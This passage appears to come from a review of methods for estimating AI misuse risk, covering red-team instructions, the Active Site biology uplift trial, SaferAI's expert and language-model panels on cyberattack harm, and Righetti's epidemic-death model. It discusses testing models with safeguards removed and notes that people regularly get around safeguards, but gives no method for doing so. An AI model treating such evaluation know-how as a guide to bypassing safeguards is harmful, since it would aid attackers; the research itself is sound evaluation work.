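Each attribute has several levels. Evaluators would choose the levels before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. This would make it harder to dismiss a worrying result afterwards as concerning the wrong sort of attacker. It would also help readers see which attackers a test leaves out. For example, Zhang reports that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and tests on beginners wouldn't have settled that question.

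Amazon's study was unusually explicit about its fictional attacker, who was a person working alone with $7,500 or, in the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000. Participants received a biography of about a page covering the attacker's life and motives. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no scientific training because they thought such people couldn't act on the model's advice. They also excluded people with more training than the participants, because those people could plan an attack without the model.

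The second exclusion is harder to justify. A trained biologist may lack only one of the skills she needs, and a model that supplies it could matter more than one that slightly improves a hopeless beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

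Giving testers a profile of an attacker doesn't make a test realistic. Reading the profile doesn't make students as determined as the attacker, and they had six hours when he might have months. The graders had instructions to allow for this. A narrow profile could also discourage testers from trying something unexpected, which is the main reason for having a red team. Organisers could avoid this by asking most testers to keep to the profile and letting a few ignore it.

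### What the testers' instructions change

Feffer and colleagues also tested whether instructions affect results. They rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name various harms more or less precisely. AI agents then followed each version, with the same attacking model and method each time. The wording of the instructions, including how precisely they named the harm, significantly affected how often the attacks succeeded.

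Language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, so changing the instructions could affect human specialists less. But developers increasingly automate red-teaming, and a person still writes the instructions. Organisers have good reason to give some direction, because testers with limited time should look for the harms that matter most. Readers need to see the instructions because they influence which harms testers look for. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisers publish their instructions in full, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some reports don't describe them at all. If two exercises reach different verdicts and neither team has published its instructions, outsiders can't tell whether the models differed or only the instructions did.

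### How a randomised uplift trial works

Students who already use AI probably differ from those who don't in other ways, such as enthusiasm or skill, so a difference in their results may not come from AI. A randomised trial assigns access to the model by chance, which makes the groups alike on average. Any difference in their results then comes from access to the model or from luck, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference luck would produce.

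Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting the result as a ratio:

*uplift ratio = performance with the model ÷ performance without it*

A ratio of 5 could mean that success rose from 1% to 5%, or from 15% to 75%, so readers also need the two rates. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small trial it may just be the result of one person's luck.

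They also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether people add anything to its work. People may even make the results worse. In the virology test, novices with AI help scored far below the latest models working by themselves.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. After everyone had taken a four-hour course on using language models, the researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet,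 and 76 access to the internet only.

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks and together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used unrelated materials for different tasks so that nobody could combine the steps into something dangerous. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

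People in the model group could use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the other group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples didn't.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the companies whose models were tested, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. These ties are a reason for caution, although Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and they published their code.

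Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full analysis. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one in assembling DNA.

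Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. They assumed that the effects on different tasks were related but not identical, so results from growing cells, where many people succeeded, could inform the estimates for harder tasks. They also accounted for differences in ability between participants.

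For a typical task of this kind, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate by 1.42. If their assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main one because they added it after the planned tests had proved too weak.

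The 1.42 also applies to only one task. A model that made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed would make someone nearly three times as likely to complete all three. But Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, partly because the models didn't help equally with all of them.

Conversation records help explain why. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Videos show how a procedure should look, which is hard to learn from text. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, although some participants may have used them more because they were struggling.

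### What so few successes can show

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site's planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. At those rates, a trial of about 150 people would have had 90% power to detect the difference. The planners' estimates were too high, as were those of outside forecasters.

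Because only five people in the internet group succeeded, the model group would have needed 13 successes, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, to pass the trial's test for statistical significance. The planners had assumed that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.1. If they had been right about that and wrong only about how hard the tasks were, around 11 people in the model group would have succeeded, and the trial would probably have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

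Whether the trial was too small depends on how large an effect would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial would almost certainly have detected an increase that large, since it would have produced about 25 successes in the model group. But a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success also doubles the expected harm, if nothing else changes. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a fivefold threshold seems much too high.

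Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests for trials that find no significant difference. In these tests, researchers name the largest effect they would consider acceptable, then test whether the real effect is smaller. Without that step, readers can easily mistake a failure to detect a difference for evidence that none exists.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with ten participants, rejects statistical power as a goal. It argues that regulators and designers don't yet need a single yes or no, so uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do. Such description is useful because it can explain results, as when Active Site's conversation records revealed why the models performed poorly at assembling DNA, which success rates alone wouldn't have shown. But developers have to decide whether to release a model,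 and a description of ten people can't show whether it makes success 10% more likely or ten times more likely.

### Newer models and other trials

The Active Site trial doesn't establish what newer models would do, because most of its results come from models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Models have since scored much higher on the virology test, and people are getting more practice using them. Hong and colleagues also point to specialised biology systems that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which were one of the main weaknesses in their trial.

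Higher test scores don't prove that novices would now succeed, though. Some of the models in the trial already outscored most specialists on the virology test, yet they improved novices' laboratory results modestly at most. If the remaining obstacle is manual skill, improved written advice may not remove it. Testing this would take another trial, with more people or easier tasks, so that enough participants succeed to measure a difference.

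Effects have been larger in trials on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of eight sets of digital biology tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This is consistent with the laboratory result, because a correct answer from a model can complete a digital task, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure.

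Developers have also run trials, often with very few people. Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic's 2025 uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, from groups of eight to ten people. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Amazon's study had far more participants, but its outcome was a written plan, which specialists could grade but nobody could ethically test.

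### What people who run these trials report

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, only one of whom worked for an AI company. Their trials covered education, employment and other subjects as well as misuse, with a median of 110 participants. The interviewees didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed. Two of its authors also worked on the Active Site trial, so the paper isn't an entirely independent view of the same problems.

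Keeping AI away from the comparison group was a common worry. Participants can open a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, adds that participants may pass advice to one another. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate rooms and a chance to admit cheating afterwards without penalty. Active Site used the first two, and four of the 76 people in its internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

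The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests than before, apparently after an unannounced update. If that happens halfway through, early and late participants receive different treatments. Developers could solve this by giving researchers access to a fixed version. Active Site chose to add new models as they came out, so it measured the effect of having the latest models that summer, not the effect of any single model.

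Another interviewee said that people often confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after a few years of practice. A short trial measures only the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both. The interviewee also warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

Trials are also difficult to compare because their results, like marginal risk, depend on the baseline. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, researchers may give the comparison group tools that would have counted as advanced a few years earlier. A third group with no AI would show AI's total effect, but the researchers would have to recruit more people and find a way to keep AI out of everything that group used.

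## How do experts turn a test score into an estimate of harm?

To turn a benchmark score or the result of an uplift trial into a number of attacks, dollars or deaths, someone has to judge what it means for a real attacker. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made two attempts to do this for cyberattacks.

### The Cybench pilot

In a 2025 pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group using a language model could complete one step of a longer attack. In the scenario, the group has tricked its way into the systems of a large American company and now needs malware that works there. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success without a language model.

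The researchers used Cybench, the benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, to describe how good the model was. Models rarely solve a hard Cybench puzzle while failing easier ones, so the hardest puzzle a model can solve is a fair summary of its ability. The researchers chose five puzzles related to writing malware, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its model could solve. They had to assume the group had already got past the model's safeguards.

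Twenty experts received invitations to the two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven answered every question. The researchers then discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked, so the results for the three hardest puzzles come from five people.

The researchers split the experts into two groups and separated colleagues from the same organisation. The experts spent 15 minutes on each puzzle: seven and a half reading a description and writing down an estimate, five discussing it within their group, and two and a half revising it. This much shortened version of the IDEA protocol also collected one number from each expert instead of a range, so the published uncertainty reflects how much the experts' estimates differed, but not how unsure each expert was.

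The experts put the group's chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 40–65% with a model that saturated Cybench. That model was hypothetical in 2025, but the higher estimate now probably applies to models that people can use, since the best ones solve nearly all puzzles of this kind.

The averages of the final estimates in each group, worked out from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published, show how much disagreement those ranges contain:

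| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

### One score, two estimates

On the fourth puzzle, the three experts in group A gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, and both experts in group B said 33%. Compared with the 25% baseline, a model that can solve this puzzle multiplies the criminals' chance of success by 2.3 according to group A, and by 1.3 according to group B. If nothing else in the risk chain changed, a type of attack that now causes $20 million in losses a year would cause about $47 million by group A's estimate and $26 million by group B's. The groups differ even more on marginal risk. From the same test result, group A estimates that the model adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success, about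 four times group B's estimate of 8.

The average of the five answers is 48%, but nobody gave an estimate close to that. The average also depends on how many people from each group stayed to the end. With two people from group A and three from group B, it would have been about 43%.

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a great deal. It also thought that the harder puzzles were close to the real work of writing malware. Group B argued, in effect, that real malware development involves many connected problems rather than isolated ones like the puzzles, so a model could solve every puzzle and still be of little use. It also thought that few criminals would know how to use a language model well.

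Some of the disagreement may have come from the discussion. Before discussing the fourth puzzle, group A's estimates were 55%, 40% and 60%, and group B's were 35% and 32%. Afterwards, the estimates within each group were closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages had grown from 18 points to 25. On the last puzzle, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. In the other group, they might have heard the opposite advice. The researchers could have checked this by showing each group the other's arguments and asking for a third estimate.

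The inference gap is the distance between what a test measures and what it implies about harm in the world. Here the gap explains almost the whole disagreement, because both groups accepted that the model could solve the puzzle but disagreed about what follows from that. More puzzles of the same kind wouldn't have helped them agree. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that come closer to the harm itself, such as uplift trials. They also suggest combining tests with different weaknesses and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is a good guide to harm.

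Later evidence gives each group some support. GPT-5.5 did much worse on web applications than on puzzles, which fits group B's view that puzzle scores overstate a model's ability. But group B's expectation that attackers would struggle to use models effectively looks less convincing now that AI agents carry out long sequences of steps with little guidance. Neither finding measures how often criminals produce working malware.

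The pilot had other problems, most of which its researchers acknowledge. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt they should raise their estimate each time, so part of the upward trend may come from the order. The question didn't specify how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, or whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had solved it once. The experts also all saw the 25% baseline before answering. They needed it to estimate uplift, but it could have anchored their answers, particularly in group B, whose answers stayed close to it.

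The experts also had very little time to understand what they were judging. One member of group A gave the fourth puzzle 60% but admitted to not following every stage of it. Few people could fully understand in seven and a half minutes a problem that took the fastest team four hours. Solve times were also an imperfect guide. The third puzzle took about three times as long as the second, but the average estimates were 35% and 36%. Some experts suspected that certain puzzles took a long time because they were tedious rather than difficult.

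### From one step to nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which extends the pilot from one step to whole attacks. It contains nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each covers all four links of the risk chain, from the number of attackers to the damage in dollars, and breaks down the chance of success by stage of the attack. Breaking an attack into parts shows which part experts disagree about, though whether it improves their estimates is disputed.

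The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on the same risk model, in which a criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The model's ten factors each depend on how capable the attackers' AI is, so each expert estimated every factor at five capability levels, making 50 estimates. The researchers again described each level by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. For each estimate, the expert answered the IDEA protocol's four questions and gave a written reason. After an online discussion led by superforecasters, the experts repeated all 50 estimates in the same way.

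The researchers limited the number of estimates to fifty per expert in two ways. They tied each factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. If every factor had depended on both benchmarks, each expert would have faced 25 combinations of levels and 250 estimates. The researchers also skipped any stage of the attack that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Even a perfect model could raise such a stage's chance of success by less than a fifth, so the estimate would hardly change the total. Even with this reduced workload, the experts left blank about 13% of the boxes where they could explain their reasons.

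#### Why quantities varied more than probabilities

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of getting through a stage. One reason is that a probability can't go above 100%, so a stage that now succeeds 25% of the time can become at most four times as likely to succeed. The number of criminal groups has no such limit, so if there are ten now, one expert can predict 20 and another 200.

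The experts also had less evidence for estimating quantities. A hacking puzzle resembles some stages of an attack, so an expert can at least consider whether a model that solved it would get through them. But the puzzle provides almost no evidence about how many people would take up ransomware or how often the police would catch them. As the benchmark tasks got harder, the experts also disagreed more about quantities, but not about probabilities. This could reflect real uncertainty about very capable models, or just be another effect of quantities having no upper limit.

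Much of the predicted harm comes from the number of criminal groups and the number of attempts each makes, the factors for which the benchmark provides the least evidence. For the most capable level of AI, the experts' median estimates were 30 groups, up from a baseline of 10, and 400 attempts a year by each group, up from 200. Multiplying the medians gives six times as many attempts, before counting any increase in the chance that each attempt succeeds.

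Some experts gave odd answers. One estimated a value a third of the baseline, which the expert seems to have overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels, which the researchers treat as breaking the expected pattern. But that answer could be reasonable. Someone who thinks that solving harder puzzles doesn't affect the number of attackers, for example, should give the same number every time.

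The experts also varied in how much wider their ranges were when they disagreed with the rest of the panel. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average was as high as 0.8 for some people and as low as 0.08 for others. An expert with a low correlation was often no less confident when far from the group than when close to it. They may have been overconfident, or they may have known something the others didn't.

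#### Combining the estimates

A computer turns these answers into estimates of yearly loss by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. It repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's answers because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more attempts, and mixing answers from different people would hide that connection. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts.

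In seven of the nine risk models, AI at the level of late 2025 raised expected losses above a baseline without useful AI. AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks raised them further. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, partly because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one model, the one for ransomware against small firms. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight.

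Among those eight, the largest increase from AI available at the time was in phishing by amateurs. The explanations generated by the language models cited AI's ability to write personal emails and gather information about victims. But neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests those abilities, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked a benchmark for deceiving people. The estimate may well be right, but it comes from general knowledge about AI and depends very little on the benchmark score.

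In the two remaining models, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, AI at the late-2025 level appeared to reduce expected losses. One explanation the language models gave was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also found that the language models often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical, which probably lowered the estimates by leaving out rare, very large losses. For example, if nine in ten successful attacks cost $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, the average loss is $10.9 million. If a language model then estimates $2 million, with a range from $1 million to $3 million, it has doubled the typical loss but cut the average to about a fifth.

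Both SaferAI studies also assume that attackers can use everything the model is able to do. To include safeguards, an analyst could add the share of attackers who get past them, *a*:

*chance of success = a × chance with the model + (1 − a) × chance without it*

If safeguards stopped 80% of criminal groups, group A's 58% for the fourth puzzle would fall to about 32% and group B's 33% would fall to about 27%, leaving the two groups only five percentage points apart. The researchers left out the effect of safeguards because people still regularly get around them on frontier models, and because some models are free to download and modify.

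### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

In biology, the most explicit conversion is a 2025 report by Luca Righetti for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic. Instead of a benchmark score, Righetti starts from the result of an imagined uplift trial and uses a chain of six factors:

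*expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share who could make the virus × share who could overcome practical obstacles × share who would try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one occurs*

His key assumption is that the trial finds an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, from about 1% to 11%. He also assumes that AI helps them produce attack plans that a panel of security specialists would rate as satisfactory. With both, and no new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the value of about $8.75 million that the US government places on a life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to roughly $100 billion. (GovAI's summary page gives somewhat lower figures: a rise from 0.1%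 to 0.6%, and about 10,000 deaths.)

A trial measures what people can do with the model, so it is closer to the harm than a puzzle is. It still covers only one of the six factors, and the headline figure depends on several other changes. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of people with doctorates in laboratory biology, from 20% to 40%, and raises that of people without a science degree from 0.1% to 1%. He assumes that twice as many people in the two less qualified groups would try, because they would know their chances were better. If only the graduates' success in the laboratory changes, his central values give a yearly chance of about 0.5%, so the trial result accounts for only about a third of the increase. Help with planning does not change the result, because he expects it to be roughly cancelled out by the lower natural ability of the people who now get that far.

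These extra assumptions are reasonable. A model that teaches graduates would probably help other people too, and a better chance of success might attract more attackers. Assuming neither effect would probably be worse. But a reader who sees "10 percentage points" turn into "12,000 deaths" could easily think the whole increase came from the trial result.

Active Site's 2025 trial, described in the previous section, was fairly similar to the one Righetti imagined, although it used a harmless virus and separate tasks. People with language models did no better on the core tasks than people without them. The trial therefore found no sign of the effect Righetti assumed, but it couldn't quite rule that effect out, because the upper end of its confidence interval was an increase of about 11 percentage points.

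The least certain factors are the ones no trial could measure. One is the chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic, which Righetti put at 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed specialists and superforecasters about this, but their answers fell into two camps and some respondents seemed confused by the question, so he gave the survey little weight and relied mostly on private conversations. There may be good security reasons for keeping those conversations private, but outsiders can't check them, and the final figure is directly proportional to the 20%.

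The report gives a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year with AI's help, so the top is about 250 times the bottom. The 11 specialists and superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar but slightly lower medians, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Because they were reviewing Righetti's model and numbers, their agreement is weaker support than separate estimates would have been.

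### Replacing the panel with language models

Nine risk models with 50 estimates each would have required about 450 estimates from every expert, so SaferAI used language models for eight of them. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked for an estimate from each. On the ransomware model, which also had human estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. If the simulated estimates were similarly low elsewhere, the other eight risk models understate what human experts would have estimated.

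Lorenz and Fritz examined this approach more thoroughly in a February 2026 paper, which they have since revised. They built panels of five simulated experts, among them a malware specialist, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In the full procedure, language models fill every role in the Delphi method, including that of facilitator. Repeating the Cybench pilot with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

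Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether the panels could predict benchmark results. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the scores and descriptions of the others, and asked it to estimate the missing score. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores. Their average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

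In the second test, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human experts on the five puzzles from SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1's estimates must therefore have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average, so its closeness to group A doesn't show that it agrees with experts better than they agree with each other. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human group and differed from group A by 12.8 points.

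The same paper compares the panels on SaferAI's ransomware study. On probabilities, the simulated panels were again close to the human experts. The quantities were a different matter. These are the median estimates for the most capable level of AI, with the two medians multiplied in the last row:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
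| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

One language model's estimate of total attempts is almost 19 times the other's. Their explanations don't help an analyst choose between them, because both mention the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited supply of victims. In SaferAI's own study, a third language model gave lower quantities than the human experts. The size and even the direction of the error depend on which model simulates the experts, so an analyst can't correct it by, for example, doubling every simulated estimate.

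The invented backgrounds matter much less than the language model. On the ransomware questions, simulated experts running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same background on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five simulated experts running on one model are closer to one opinion than to five, and their agreement is a poor measure of how certain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread in the first round and the differences between models.

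#### A misread question

The ransomware experts, both human and simulated, had to estimate the size of a ransom. Their information sheet gave two figures: about 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among those who do is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which is the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing.

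Lorenz and Fritz found the cause of the low ransom figure in the language models' recorded reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. All the simulated experts then started close to $550,000. Repeating the question with a human panel would have taken more of busy people's time. But the researchers knew where to look because they had human answers to compare against. If their risk model had relied on language models alone, they would have had no sign that the ransom figure was more than three times too low.

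The second round made one panel worse. The only Claude Opus 4.1 expert who had read the question correctly began at $575,000, then cut the estimate to $275,000 after learning that the others' estimates were much lower. Members of human Delphi panels can also abandon a correct answer to move closer to a mistaken majority.

### Does any of this show accuracy about harm?

Predicting benchmark scores is much easier than predicting harm. In one example, a simulated expert guessed that GPT-4o would score about 30%, reasoning that it was weaker than a system that had scored 60% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. That is sensible, but it works because the panel could see the scores of similar systems, and nobody has a comparable list of how many extra ransomware attacks each past AI model caused.

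The panels also used surprisingly little information about what the benchmarks tested. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of both the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Adding the names of the AI systems produced most of the improvement, while adding a description of the benchmark barely helped. The language models evidently had information about which systems were strong and could use it to place another system among them. Estimating harm would require information about what solving a task implies for an attacker, and this test barely measures whether the models have it.

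The largest errors on one benchmark came when the hidden system was better than any the panel had seen. This is worrying, since people usually want a risk estimate for a new model because it is better than its predecessors. The simulated experts were also too confident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Agreement with human experts doesn't prove accuracy either, because nobody knows whether the experts were right. Groups A and B can't both have been right, and agreeing closely with one means disagreeing with the other. Human experts and language models may also make the same mistakes. Both SaferAI studies came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. But that data presumably included a great deal of security experts' writing. If those experts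 generally overestimate how much puzzle-solving helps criminals, a language model trained on their writing will tend to do the same.

Lorenz and Fritz accept most of this. They treat accurate prediction of benchmark scores as a condition that any reliable method must meet, and agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong. They don't claim that either proves the estimates right. If simulated panels had failed to predict benchmark scores, that would have been a good reason to reject them, but they predicted the scores well enough to avoid this. Simulated panels are also cheap enough to be useful before anyone trusts their estimates. A researcher could use one to find ambiguous questions before a human panel meets, or to see which of a hundred factors change the result enough to be worth an expert's time.

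A harder test would be to have simulated and human panels predict the results of uplift trials before the trials finish. Those results depend on what people manage to do with a model, so a panel couldn't predict them just by knowing which models score well. Accurate predictions would be evidence about one step in the chain, but they wouldn't show whether 27 or 175 criminal groups would take up ransomware.

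## Should experts estimate each step of an attack or the total harm?

SaferAI's panels estimated each step of the risk chain separately, and a computer multiplied their answers. The researchers could instead have described the AI model to the experts and asked how much damage it would do in a year. AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued for that simpler question in a 2026 exchange with Jakub Krys of SaferAI.

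### The case for asking about the total

Roger expected direct estimates to be more accurate, especially when experts know much more about a model than its benchmark scores. Someone who has watched the model attempt an attack and seen where it fails can use all of that knowledge to estimate yearly damage, but can't use most of it when asked about the hardest puzzle the model can solve.

He also objected that a step-by-step model leaves out how people react. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of a type of attack that now costs $20 million a year. If nothing else changes, losses rise to $40 million. If the extra profit also attracts 50% more attackers, losses rise to $60 million. If instead victims respond with better backups that halve the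 cost of each attack, losses stay at $20 million. A formula accounts for these reactions only if its builders include them, but an expert estimating the total can weigh them without writing equations.

Roger was happy for experts to explain their estimates with explicit calculations, because others can then check the reasoning. He thought the answers to narrow questions should inform a judgement about the total, but he objected to using a fixed formula to produce the final number.

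### The case for narrow questions

Krys replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. Even then, they often interpreted the same question differently, and he worried that with a broad question each expert would imagine a different scenario. An estimate of total harm also doesn't show where the risk comes from. If most of the increase comes from one step, defenders can concentrate on that step and evaluators can build a test for it. Experts could describe the main causes in words, but an explicit chain of steps shows exactly where two experts disagree.

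He also preferred narrow questions because experts agree about them more easily. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine or about something the steps leave out. For example, three experts might all accept that 10 groups will make 200 attempts each, that 1% of attempts will succeed, and that each success will cause $1 million in damage. Multiplying these gives $20 million. But one expert might estimate the total at $5 million because she expects defenders to adapt, and another at $100 million because he expects imitators. A panel asked only about the steps would report $20 million with hardly any uncertainty.

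Krys answered that experts may disagree about a total only because they have different scenarios in mind. Narrow questions get everyone to consider the same scenario, so any remaining differences are about the answer. That is a good reply when the scenarios differ by accident, for example if one expert counts only ransoms and another includes lost business. It is much weaker when experts have thought about how defenders would react and reached different conclusions, because fixing the scenario then hides a disagreement that a decision-maker needs to know about. Krys accepted that averaging over experts' different interpretations might be useful, and said that SaferAI hadn't tested this. He also wasn't sure whether narrow questions would still help once a formula had combined the answers.

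### Does breaking up a question improve accuracy?

Breaking a hard estimate into easier parts is called decomposition. Krys cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in its favour, but noted that they were old and might not apply to AI risk. Other research suggests that whether decomposition helps depends on the question. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies of estimates made by multiplying parts together. Decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems where the true value was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six other problems. In further experiments by MacGregor and Armstrong, 280 people made 1,078 estimates, and decomposition again improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain values.

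Suppose an estimate is the product of four numbers, and people typically get each one wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. That is better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of two. Decomposition therefore helps most when people would otherwise have almost no idea of the answer.

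If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to such correlated errors. They are a real risk here because an expert who overrates criminals' skill will probably do so at every step of an attack.

Adding steps also has drawbacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites research showing that simple forecasting models generally match or beat complex ones, particularly when data are sparse. The builders of a complex model also make more choices that readers can't easily check. These are reasons to use few steps, but they don't show that a single direct question is best.

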